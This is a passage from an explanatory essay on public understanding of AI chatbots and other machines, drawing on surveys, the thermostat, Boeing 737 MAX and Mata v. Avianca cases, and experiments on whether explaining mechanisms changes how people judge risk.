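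Mishra argues that the mistake matters because people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts are likely to trust it too much. This is plausible, but his figures do not establish it. They show how many people think chatbots use a database and how many do not know that chatbots make things up, but not whether these are the same people, which anyone with the dataset could check. Even then, someone might wrongly believe that a chatbot uses a database but have learned from experience that much of what it contains is wrong.

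For the task of using a chatbot safely, what-if questions of the kind that de Jong and De Haro recommend would be a better test than a choice between descriptions. Two examples are:

- **If you ask the same question twice, will you get the same words both times?** Someone who imagines a database should say yes, while someone who knows that the model generates text should expect the wording to vary.
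- **If no source contains the answer, what will the chatbot do?** A database with no entry would return nothing. A language model may admit that it does not know, but it may also write a convincing answer, as lawyers have discovered after citing court cases that did not exist.

A person could answer both correctly from experience or from a warning, without knowing anything about prediction. For this task, that would be enough.

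### Failures that people notice, and failures that they miss

People who know that chatbots make things up know about one kind of failure. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range with 960 participants in the United States. They based 24 short scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso on publicly reported incidents. In one, the participant is preparing a trivia night and asks Waso for all the African countries that begin with K. In another, the participant is cooking for a friend with a nut allergy and asks for nut-free recipes.

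Each scenario illustrated one or more of 12 types of failure, including hallucination, poor training data and malicious use. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in a chatbot's output, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, with decisions about how to design or release the system, such as how its developers collected and used data. Li and colleagues conclude that people can use generative AI competently without knowing about harmful practices in its development.

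This is roughly what one would expect if people learn about AI mostly by using it. Someone who knows Africa can spot a wrong answer about Kenya, but users cannot see the training data, and a single answer rarely reveals what it contains. For anyone judging a chatbot's dangers or voting on rules for its developers, the failures people tend to miss may matter as much as those they see.

Naming the cause of a failure is difficult even for specialists. Eight experts in responsible AI checked the 24 scenarios. Li and colleagues reclassified two to match the experts' consensus and accepted that another four could plausibly illustrate additional types of failure. So a participant who gives a different cause from the official one has not necessarily misunderstood what went wrong.

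Li and colleagues also describe a scheme from computing education with three perspectives on AI: how it works, what its effects are, and how to use it. These correspond closely to mechanistic understanding, knowledge of consequences and functional understanding. A review they cite found that tests of AI literacy tend to cover only one of the three, so a high score may be weak evidence of how a person would do on the other two.

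### Who trusts chatbots

For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. The share who at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of information from chatbots ranged from 63% for elections to 71% for public services, with climate change, legal matters and health in between. Only 38% had that much trust in a chatbot's advice on personal relationships. On most subjects, people trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television, and much more than social media.

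Many respondents had mixed feelings about chatbots. Some 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have been both.

Using chatbots at least once a week was by far the best predictor of trusting them. After adjustment for age, gender, education and politics, the odds that a regular user trusted a chatbot were between 3.3 and 4.5 times the odds for other respondents, depending on the topic. If half of the other respondents trusted chatbots, odds four times as high would mean that 80% of regular users did. Regular users were also much less likely to worry about the risks. A university degree made no detectable difference to people's overall attitude.

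The respondents had all joined an online platform that pays people to take part in research, so they were probably more comfortable with computers than most of the population. Nearly 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The estimates of use are therefore too high for the country as a whole, and the estimates of trust may be as well. About 89% of respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good. If they were rating their ability to get things done with a computer, research on the illusion of explanatory depth suggests they may be about right. But their ratings would be a poor guide to whether they could explain how a chatbot works, which Enock and Margetts did not ask.

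### Why these correlations do not show cause

Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel (2025) report that people with lower AI literacy tend to be more open to using AI. Li and colleagues cite a study with a similar pattern, in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks in it, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. These associations are not enough to conclude that teaching people how AI works would make them more cautious.

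That may be true, but the correlation could also arise in the opposite direction. People who already distrust AI have a reason to read about its faults, and so come to know more. Or some third characteristic could lead people both to learn about AI and to be wary of it. A small invented example shows how this would work. Suppose that half of a group of 100 people are sceptical by temperament and half are not, and that reading about AI changes nobody's mind:

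| | Sceptical by temperament | Not sceptical | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have read about AI | 30 people, of whom 9 are keen to use it | 10 people, of whom 7 are keen | 16 of 40 keen (40%) |
| Have not read about AI | 20 people, of whom 6 are keen | 40 people, of whom 28 are keen | 34 of 60 keen (57%) |

Among the sceptics, 30% are keen on AI whether or not they have read about it, and among the rest 70% are. A survey that did not measure temperament would show that people who had read about AI were 17 points less keen, because sceptics are more likely to have read about it. A campaign to make everybody read about AI would not change how keen people are.

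The link between use and trust in Britain has the same problem. Using a chatbot may teach people to trust it, but people who trusted chatbots from the start are also more likely to become regular users, and those who caught a bad mistake may have stopped using them. Enock and Margetts adjusted for several characteristics, such as age and education, but they could adjust only for what the survey measured. The correlation also does not show whether the trust is misplaced. Regular users might trust chatbots more because they have learned which questions to ask them.

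Findings about people's knowledge also depend on how researchers measure it. Some tests of AI literacy use questions with right and wrong answers, while others rely on people's ratings of their own knowledge. Self-ratings mix what people know with how confident they are, and confidence may itself be related to enthusiasm for technology. Two surveys of the same population could therefore produce opposite relationships between "knowledge" and trust if one measured what people could explain and the other relied on their own estimates of that ability.

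In experiments on the illusion, Meyers and colleagues randomly assigned people to explain something or copy out a text, so temperament could not account for the difference between the groups. Researchers can likewise test whether knowing how AI works changes how people judge it, by teaching the mechanism to a randomly chosen group and comparing that group's judgments with everyone else's.

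## Cases where users knew what a system did but not how

Surveys can show what people don't know about a machine, but not how this affects them. Evidence of the effects comes mostly from individual cases in which people used a system and somebody later worked out what they had believed about it. The home thermostat is a useful first case because mistakes about it do little harm and the researcher who studied it wasn't investigating a failure.

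### Thermostats that people treat as taps

In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) studied how Americans thought their heating thermostats worked. He interviewed 30 households in Michigan about energy in general, then 12 people in more detail about keeping warm, and found two theories. In the *feedback theory*, the thermostat measures the room's temperature and turns the furnace on when the room is colder than the setting and off when it is warm enough. In the *valve theory*, the dial controls how strongly the furnace heats, as a tap controls the flow of water.

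Heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially right. These furnaces ran at a fixed rate, so a thermostat could control only how long they ran. If such a furnace warms a house by four degrees an hour, it needs two hours to get from 12 to 20 degrees, whether the dial is at 20 or 28. At 28, the furnace keeps running after the house reaches 20.

The fullest account of the valve theory came from Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, who compared the dial to a car's accelerator. He told Kempton that he was too ignorant about thermostats to describe one technically. But when Kempton asked how it worked in relation to what he did with it, Bill immediately gave a detailed theory. He had heard his parents' furnace turning itself on and off at night, but decided that theirs must be a more sophisticated kind.

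Two of the 12 people held the complete valve theory and at least three more held part of it. Kempton also had figures from two other studies. In Wales, 62% of residents of 38 new houses thought a cold house would warm up faster with the thermostat turned up full. Among 43 students in Massachusetts, between 24% and 46% would have set the dial too high for the same reason, depending on what the researchers had asked them first. Kempton estimated from these figures that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but the estimate is rough because the samples were small and came from particular places.

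Kempton's more surprising claim is that the wrong theory often gives the right advice:

| Question | Valve theory | Feedback theory on its own | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I turn the dial up in very cold weather? | Yes | No need | Often yes, because draughty rooms get colder |
| If I come home to a cold house, will a higher setting make me comfortable sooner? | Yes | No | Yes, because the walls and furniture are still cold when the air reaches its usual temperature |
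| Does turning the dial down at night save fuel? | Yes | Not clear | Yes |
| Do I need to keep adjusting the dial? | Yes | No | No |

One woman's husband used the feedback theory to argue, wrongly, against turning the heat down at night. He thought that reheating everything in the house from 55 to 65 degrees Fahrenheit would take more fuel than keeping it at 65. But if the house is at 65 in the evening and again the next morning, the furnace has to supply exactly as much heat as escaped in between, and less heat escapes from a cooler house. He was right about the thermostat but had no theory of heat loss. Kempton worried that teaching people the feedback theory would lead more of them to make this mistake, which would waste far more energy than the valve theorists' habit of leaving the dial too high.

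It is harder to show that people's theories determine what they do. Kempton had automatic records from 26 houses in New Jersey, and in one of them somebody changed the setting at least hourly whenever the household was awake. That seems to fit the valve theory, but Kempton had not interviewed the family and acknowledged that they might have disagreed about the temperature. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* covers a year of radiator settings from 47 flats, in which about a quarter of households hardly touched the controls, so their theories can't have made much difference to their heating.

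Bill could have saved himself trouble without learning about the switch inside the thermostat. He needed only a fuller account of its function, such as "set the temperature you want, leave it there, and turn it down at night". That advice also suits newer boilers and heat pumps that vary their output, for which the valve theory is partly true.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Bill risked only a stuffy room and a higher bill. Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, did not know about a system that could push their aircraft into a dive.

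Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward. When the wings were at a steep angle to the oncoming air, the engines tended to lift the nose higher. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots also tilt the stabiliser, which they call trimming, so that they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. They use thumb switches that run an electric motor, or turn a wheel beside the seat by hand.

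MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the aircraft's angle to the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in normal flight. A pilot could stop it with the thumb switches, but it would start again about five seconds after the pilot let go.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the agreement of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The company argued that the system would run in the background, in conditions airline pilots would hardly ever meet, and that pilots could treat any fault as runaway trim, for which they already had a checklist. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), found that Boeing also had commercial reasons. It wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without simulator training,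 which a new system might have required. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report and were as critical of the FAA as of Boeing. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the main factors they blamed, including pressure to keep up production, a culture of concealment, and faulty assumptions about the design and about how pilots would perform.

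On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX with a faulty sensor crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the captain had corrected the trim more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who corrected it less, and the nose went down.

The same aircraft had developed the same fault on its previous flight. That crew's manual did not mention MCAS either, but a third pilot was in the cockpit, and they eventually switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta using the hand wheel. They could do this without knowing why the trim was moving, as long as they noticed the movement and knew which switches would stop it. Their flight gives some support to Boeing's assumption that pilots could manage without knowing about MCAS, but an airliner needs a procedure that works for nearly every crew.

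Nobody had told the Lion Air pilots that the function existed, so they are not a simple example of people who knew what a system did but not how it worked.

Boeing tried to correct this with a bulletin to airlines on 6 November 2018. It warned that a false sensor reading could make the trim push the nose down for up to ten seconds at a time, and that the movement would stop when pilots used the thumb switches but could start again five seconds later. It told pilots to switch off the electric trim and use the hand wheel. A note added that the controls might be unusually heavy at first, and that pilots could relieve this with the thumb switches before switching off the trim. The bulletin did not mention MCAS by name; Boeing did so in a message to airlines a few days later. Pilots now had a functional account of the fault that covered its signs, timing and a response.

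On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX failed just after take-off, and MCAS pushed the nose down twice. According to Ethiopian investigators, the crew recognised the problem and switched off the electric trim, but the stabiliser was still far out of position. The engines were still near take-off power, and the aircraft soon exceeded its maximum permitted speed. The pilots could not turn the hand wheel against the force of the air on the tail. After about two and a half minutes they apparently switched the electric trim back on, and used the thumb switches only briefly. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The crash killed 157 people, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*.

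Some knowledge of the mechanism might have helped here. The force of the air on a surface grows roughly with the square of the speed, so it is about twice as strong at 350 knots as at 250. A pilot with this in mind would have had a reason to slow down, and to bring the stabiliser back with the thumb switches before turning off the motor. A checklist that told pilots to do those two things first would have been as useful and required no physics, but someone who understood the mechanism would have had to write it.

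Investigators disagree about how much the crew contributed. The Ethiopian authorities' final report blamed MCAS. American and French investigators objected that the report paid too little attention to the pilots' actions, such as leaving the engines at high power. If the objection is right, the crew may have lacked practice more than information. They had very little time to apply what they knew, and several warnings were going off at once. The House committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS fault in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

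Regulators required Boeing to change MCAS itself rather than relying on better-informed pilots. Before the MAX could return to service, Boeing had to make MCAS compare both sensors and stop it from pushing the nose down repeatedly. Pilots also had to practise in a simulator.

### Cruise control and a slow motorcycle

Motorists can buy a partly self-driving car without any training in how to use it. Adaptive cruise control, for example, keeps a car at the driver's chosen speed and slows it to keep a gap behind a slower vehicle. *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) reports a test of what happens when drivers don't know the limits of adaptive cruise control. The researchers ran the study in a driving simulator at the University of Iowa for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity.

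Researchers selected 78 drivers who had scored either high or low on a four-question quiz about such systems. The low scorers received brief instructions on working the controls. The high scorers also learned what the system could do in various situations and where it might fail. Both groups had a practice drive, took a longer test of their understanding, and then drove for about 40 minutes.

| | Strong understanding (39 drivers) | Weak understanding (39 drivers) |
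|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the system's functions and controls | 94% | 79% |
| Correct answers on its limitations | 92% | 47% |
| Felt that their knowledge had improved during the study | 95% | 92% |
| Had driven a car with the system before | 18 | 3 |
| Collisions in the simulator | 3 | 5 |

The weaker group knew a good deal about what the system did, but their answers about its limitations were not much better than guesses. Nearly all of them still felt they had learned something, and they had in fact learned about the controls.

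In one event, the car ahead changed lanes, revealing a slow motorcycle. The researchers had programmed their system to ignore the motorcycle because real systems sometimes miss small vehicles. The participant's car therefore sped up towards it to get back to 70 miles an hour, and other traffic made it difficult to change lanes quickly. Five drivers from the weaker group and two from the stronger group hit the motorcycle. The remaining collision was with a vehicle that had drifted towards the edge of the lane.

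Eight collisions are too few to show that the groups really differed. The three events in which the system did not react to an obstacle provide better evidence. In these, drivers in the weaker group came significantly closer to the obstacles and tended to switch the system off later, though the timing difference fell just short of statistical significance. When the system did react, by slowing down for a slow car, the stronger group were more likely to switch it off but no quicker to do so.

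The drivers who knew more might have reacted better anyway. Gaspar and colleagues did not assign people to the groups at random, and many more drivers in the group that knew more had used the system on real roads. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of their training from the effect of what people already knew.

The stronger group mostly learned more about what the system does, including when it fails, such as that it may miss a motorcycle. They also learned a little about how it works, for instance that the radar picks up only what is directly in front of it. From this fact a driver can work out several limitations, such as that the system may be slow to notice a car merging from the side, or may lose track of the car ahead on a bend. But the driver might also wrongly conclude that the system will always stop for a stationary car straight ahead. Many systems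 ignore some radar echoes from stationary objects, because otherwise the car might brake for signs and bridges. The study did not compare teaching a list of limitations with explaining the radar, so it can't show which is the better lesson.

Drivers learn these limits slowly in ordinary driving, because the system works most of the time. In a later experiment, the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) exposed drivers to different numbers and kinds of situations that the system could not handle. ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS* reports that these drivers understood the system better than those who had met only routine events. Drivers can learn this way without any lesson on radar, and they can do it safely in a simulator.

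Users who know that a system might fail do not always act in time. Gaspar and colleagues cite a study of a more automated car in which some drivers looked at an object in the road several seconds before hitting it but did nothing. The researchers who ran that study thought these drivers had been unsure whether the car would respond.

### Court cases that a chatbot invented

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, looked for earlier decisions that would let the case go ahead. His firm's legal database gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he had never used before. He assumed that it was "like a super search engine". In the 2025 poll,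 45% of Americans similarly thought that chatbots look up their answers.

ChatGPT made up the decisions Schwartz asked for. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a docket number, a panel of real judges and quotations from other cases, several of which were also invented. Schwartz looked for the full text but could not find it. He testified that he thought the case was unpublished, under appeal or hard to obtain.

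Those explanations would make sense if ChatGPT were a search engine, which finds only documents that exist. Because he thought it was one, he treated the strongest warning sign as a minor inconvenience. He later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case existed and was available in two well-known legal databases. Someone who knew that a language model generates such an answer the same way it had generated the case would have seen little point in asking.

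This case supports teaching mechanism better than the thermostat does, but the lawyers could have avoided the disaster without knowing anything about language models. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, as long as lawyers check that their filings are accurate. Anyone who tried to read each case in full before citing it would have found that they couldn't. Even the excerpt of *Varghese* made little sense. It begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into a complaint by another who was refused a seat on an overbooked flight. Peter LoDuca signed the filing without reading any of the cases because he trusted Schwartz, his colleague of more than 25 years, and a lesson on language models would not have changed that.

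There is also reason to doubt that Schwartz was as ignorant as he claimed. He said that until early May 2023 he could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented several cases. Castel did not believe him, because by then Schwartz had read Avianca's statement that its lawyers could not find the cases, had understood that the court could not find them either, and had searched for *Varghese* himself. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had come clean in March or April. He imposed a $5,000 penalty, shared by the lawyers and their firm (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, Castel, 2023). Schwartz's account is the best-known example of someone mistaking a chatbot for a search engine, but he had a strong motive to claim that he had made that mistake.

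The case received worldwide publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison expected it to keep other lawyers from making the same mistake. Two years later, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive. The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, most of it fake citations. At the end of 2025 it contained about 712 decisions, roughly 90% of them from that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026), but professionals make the same mistake. In October 2026, a federal appeals court took a case away from a Mississippi judge after his law clerk used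 an AI tool to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision (Dechert, *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage*, 2026).

The number of new cases seems to be falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, the technology has improved more than its users' understanding of it.

Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from the summer of 2026. The first three quarters of that year, plus 117 cases so far in the fourth, total 1,390. If these are all the database's cases from 2026, the other 944 date from earlier years. The database held only about 712 cases at the end of 2025, so he must have added more than 200 older ones since then.

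Some legal research tools now search real documents before they write an answer, so "super search engine" describes them better than it described ChatGPT in 2023. But they still produce false material, in 17% to 33% of answers according to a 2025 article cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who learned only that ChatGPT doesn't look things up might trust a newer tool too much because it does. The rule to read every case before citing it works for both kinds of tool.

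### What such cases can't show

Investigators study the flights that crash, and judges write about the fake citations that somebody notices. Charlotin says his database doesn't cover every fake citation in court filings. It also can't include the far more numerous occasions when a lawyer used a chatbot and nothing went wrong. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, and Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered.

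Without data on those uneventful occasions, nobody can tell whether ignorance of the mechanism caused the failures. Suppose 45% of lawyers believe chatbots look up their answers. Then about 45% of the lawyers in the database would believe it even if the belief made no difference. To show that the belief does harm, researchers would also have to question lawyers who stayed out of trouble and find it less common among them.

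How cases are selected can also hide those in which knowing the mechanism misled someone. Kempton met the husband with the faulty argument about night-time heating only because he was interviewing ordinary households, and an accident investigator would never have met him.

Hindsight is another problem. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who know an event's outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't. After a crash, it can seem obvious that every pilot should have had in mind the force needed to turn a hand wheel at high speed, but this was one of thousands of facts about the aircraft, and nobody could remember a course that covered them all.

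The two MAX crashes are unusually close to a test of whether knowing the missing fact would have been enough. After the first crash, Boeing sent a bulletin with the information the pilots had lacked to every airline that flew the aircraft. Four months later, another crew crashed even though they appear to have recognised the fault. But this evidence is also selective, because a flight would have attracted far less attention if the bulletin had helped its crew deal with a faulty sensor and land safely.

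## Experiments on whether explaining the mechanism changes how people judge a risk

Boeing had to choose which facts about MCAS to put in its bulletin. Anyone who warns the public about a danger must make a similar choice, because no warning can cover everything and readers forget much of what it covers. Risk communication researchers have a method for choosing, and several experiments have tested whether explaining the mechanism helps people judge a danger.

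### Choosing what to explain

Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2012), in *Our Mental Models Approach*, a chapter of the book *Risk Communication* (2001) that later appeared online, start from the rule that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but do not already. Their method, the *mental models approach*, has five steps:

1. Researchers ask experts how the hazard arises and what people can do about it. They draw the answers as an influence diagram, with an arrow from each factor to whatever it affects. The decisions that readers face determine what goes into the diagram.
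2. They interview members of the public, beginning with very open questions, and compare the answers with the diagram.
3. They give a larger group a questionnaire to find out how common each gap or mistake is.
4. They write the message, giving priority to facts that would change the most people's decisions.
5. They test drafts on readers and revise them.

Experts need the interviews because they can't rely on their own sense of what is obvious. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff note in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (2023) that people overestimate how well they understand one another, especially when their backgrounds differ.

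An early application was to radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer. Householders have to decide whether to test for it and, if the level is high, whether to pay for repairs that keep it out. In interviews that Bostrom, Fischhoff and Granger Morgan published in 1992, some people thought radon contaminated a house permanently. Anyone who believes this has little reason to buy a test, because a bad result would mean the house was ruined. Half of any quantity of radon decays in 3.8 days, so once no more gets in, less than 1% remains after a month, even with the windows shut.

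That fact about the mechanism belongs in a leaflet because, unlike the chain of decay that turns uranium into radon, it changes what a householder should do. Kieras and Bovair found much the same with their control panel, where an explanation helped if people could infer from it what to do.

Readers can remember a fact without being able to use it. In *Evaluating Risk Communications*, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994) therefore compared three radon brochures by having readers solve problems and think aloud, as well as take a true-or-false test on which they could say they were unsure.

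### Four hundred words on global warming

Ranney and Clark (2016) go further in *Climate Change Conceptual Change*, arguing that understanding a mechanism can help people decide which to believe when authorities disagree. Somebody who understands how greenhouse gases warm the earth can ask why adding more would make no difference, and those who deny global warming have no competing mechanism to offer.

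The explanation is that sunlight arrives largely as visible light and warms the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared light. Greenhouse gases absorb infrared, so the energy takes longer to escape into space. When people add more of these gases, the energy takes even longer to escape, and the earth gets warmer.

The researchers surveyed 270 people in San Diego, and none mentioned the difference between incoming visible light and outgoing infrared. About 74% wrongly named damage to the ozone layer as a major cause of warming. Yet 80% accepted the scientists' conclusion that the earth was warming, without giving the scientists' explanation for it.

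Ranney and Clark then asked other people to explain global warming, gave them a 400-word account of the mechanism, and questioned them again. Two of these experiments also included a later test:

| | Knowledge of mechanism (0–9): before, after, later | Acceptance of warming (1–9): before, after, later |
|---|---|---|
| 80 Berkeley students, retested after about 4 days | 3.8, 6.5, 6.3 | 6.20, 6.54, 6.44 |
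| 38 online workers (28 of them retested after about 5.5 days) | 1.9, 4.8, 3.9 | 6.3, 6.6, 6.6 |

The students learned a great deal, but their opinions changed little. Their opinion ratings rose by 0.34 points from 6.20 on a scale that ends at 9, which Ranney and Clark describe as 12% of the possible 2.80-point increase.

In a longer version, 63 high-school pupils had three 15-minute lessons on the mechanism. After 34 days, pupils who had also learned six relevant statistics scored 0.8 points above their starting level on a four-point knowledge scale, compared with 0.3 points for those who had learned unrelated statistics. Learning a few striking, relevant numbers seems to have helped pupils remember the explanation.

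In another experiment, 38 people guessed seven quantities connected with climate change and then learned the true values, without any explanation of the mechanism. Their acceptance rose from 6.4 to 6.8, at least as large a rise as the 400-word explanation had produced, so explaining the mechanism was not necessary to shift opinion. Unlike the explanation, the statistics made people feel less knowledgeable.

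Facts can also lower acceptance. When Berkeley students learned eight true but misleading statistics, their acceptance averaged 5.9, compared with 6.5 among other students who had not yet seen any. Ranney and Clark predict that people who know the mechanism would resist such statistics better, which would be an advantage over knowing only the conclusion, but they did not test this prediction.

The experiments with the 400-word text also had no group that read a different text of the same length, so some of the change in opinion may have come simply from spending time on the subject. The researchers included groups who answered no questions beforehand, to check whether participants were just giving the answers the experimenters seemed to want, but those groups cannot show whether another text would have worked as well.

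The legal scholar Dan Kahan doubts that better public knowledge of science will settle the conflict over climate change, because people's views depend heavily on the groups they belong to. Ranney and Clark reply that surveys of general scientific knowledge cannot measure the effect of learning a mechanism that almost nobody knows. They also found no sign that conservatives reacted against the explanation, but the relevant correlation came from only 38 people, too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction. They cite then-unpublished German experiments with similar results.

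Their participants had just failed to explain global warming. In Humiston's experiment on policies, failing to give an explanation made people harder to persuade. Perhaps the results differed because the 400 words gave participants the explanation they had found they lacked.

### Warnings about chatbots and health

The most direct test with AI is *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about people who ask chatbots for health information. The researchers randomly assigned 500 American adults to five groups. The comparison group saw only the usual small disclaimer, "AI can make mistakes", at the bottom of a simulated chatbot.

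The other four groups first read cards that each named a risk, gave an example of a conversation about health, and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Two groups read about general risks of language models and two about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards explaining the mechanism, for example that a model generates text from probabilities and that its statements are hard to trace to a source.

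The risk cards that didn't explain the mechanism gave people functional understanding, because they described what chatbots do wrong. The experiment therefore tests what explaining the mechanism adds to a description of failures.

Everyone then saw the same five conversations, on prediabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating. They rated 11 statements about their trust in AI for health information and answered one question about their confidence in deciding when to use it, all on five-point scales. Trust averaged 3.13 among those who saw only the disclaimer and 2.73 among those who saw any set of cards.

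| Comparison | Effect on trust | Effect on confidence in deciding when to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards, compared with the disclaimer | *d* = −0.45, *p* < .001 | *d* = −0.14, *p* = .227 |
| Health-specific risks, compared with general ones | *d* = −0.26, *p* = .021 | *d* = 0.06, *p* = .689 |
| Mechanism added, compared with risks alone | *d* = −0.21, *p* = .071 | *d* = −0.06, *p* = .773 |

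The effect size *d* is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve and one person is picked at random from each group, a *d* of −0.45 means that the person who saw only the disclaimer would be more trusting about 62% of the time. For the mechanism cards, the person who had not read them would be more trusting about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

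The *p* of .071 means that if the mechanism cards had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 7% of such experiments. Researchers conventionally require less than 5%. A second test of the same data gave .046, just under that limit, so the result is borderline.

Explaining the mechanism could have affected trust without the experiment detecting it. Zhou and colleagues planned their experiment to detect effects of about 0.5, and with roughly 190 people on each side of this comparison, they had only about an even chance of detecting a true effect of 0.21. Any effect there was may also not be due to the mechanism alone. The groups who were told the mechanism read more cards, and a few extra cards of warnings might have lowered their trust just as much.

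The finding on confidence is less ambiguous. Mechanism made almost no difference, and the small difference was in the wrong direction.

### What people already knew

Before the experiment, participants answered two multiple-choice questions about language models. One was about what such a model does, and the correct answer was that it predicts the next word from the words before it. The other was about how to treat the information it provides. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who scored lowest trusted AI most and were most confident that they knew when to use it.

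The risk cards also had the largest effect on people who had got both questions wrong. The researchers estimate that the cards lowered trust by roughly 0.7 points in this group and by about 0.1 points among people who had got both right. Confidence fell by about half a point in the first group and rose by about a quarter of a point in the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that people need some knowledge of AI before they can use a list of risks to make a decision.

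This is plausible, and the evidence is stronger than a survey linking AI literacy to attitudes, because the researchers randomly chose who read the cards. But they did not randomize knowledge of AI, so the knowledgeable participants may have differed in other ways. They also tested at least ten such relationships, so the result for trust (*p* = .033) could easily be a false positive, though the result for confidence (*p* = .001) is harder to dismiss.

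The correct answer to the quiz's second question was that a model's answers need checking and are not necessarily more trustworthy than other internet sources. People who trust chatbots completely would tend to get this wrong, so part of the link between low knowledge and high trust comes from how the researchers measured knowledge.

Participants' written comments show that explanations can be misunderstood or disbelieved. One person took an example about privacy to mean that the AI could fetch a real person's medical records. Others doubted the cards on mechanism because they did not match their experience, and one objected that chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes". That was a reasonable objection to a general statement about sources, since some chatbots do search the web.

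### Why lower trust is not better judgement

Two warnings could lead to the same score on a trust questionnaire but differ in how many mistakes they help a person catch. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 answers about health, ten of which are wrong, and eight of the wrong ones are among the 20 answers that mention a dose. If a general warning leads her to check 50 answers at random, she will catch about five mistakes and check about 45 correct answers. If she is warned that chatbots are unreliable about doses, she can check just the 20 answers that mention one and catch eight mistakes.

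Zhou and colleagues did not ask participants to tell good answers from bad ones, so their results cannot show whether the cards improved judgement, though preferences for particular uses offer a hint. The cards made participants less inclined to choose a chatbot over a traditional search for medical questions and for help in living with an impairment. They had no detectable effect for emotional companionship, for which participants preferred the chatbot whether or not they had read the cards. Participants may have applied the warnings where factual mistakes matter most, or they may have overlooked the risks of confiding in a chatbot.

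Many participants wrote that they would be more careful and verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how. Under the mental models approach, this would count as a fault in the message. The researchers had taken the risks from lists written for specialists, not from interviews about the decisions users face.

Higher confidence would not have proved success either, because the question measured how sure people were rather than how often they were right. Most people overestimate how well they understand machines, so a drop in confidence may be an improvement for someone who got both quiz questions wrong.

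### Explaining the machine or its uses

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) come closer to comparing mechanism with function directly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*. They made three videos, each under five minutes long and based on a different one of Dennett's stances. The first explained how a language model produces text, the second described the tasks it suits, and the third presented it as a companion with intentions of its own. The videos were otherwise as alike as possible, and a fourth group watched no video.

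In an experiment with 470 people, those who watched a video presenting language models as companions attributed more mental abilities to the models, such as having intentions, than the other groups did. A video explaining how the models work did not change these beliefs, and neither did one about their uses.

A second experiment, with 604 people, also tested whether they relied on a model's answers to factual questions. The mechanism video made people less likely to rely on answers that were logically inconsistent. This is better evidence of improved judgement than a fall in trust, because people should distrust an answer that contradicts itself. But they can spot a contradiction by reading carefully. To avoid relying on a false answer that is consistent, like many of the court cases that ChatGPT invented, they need outside knowledge or a habit of checking.

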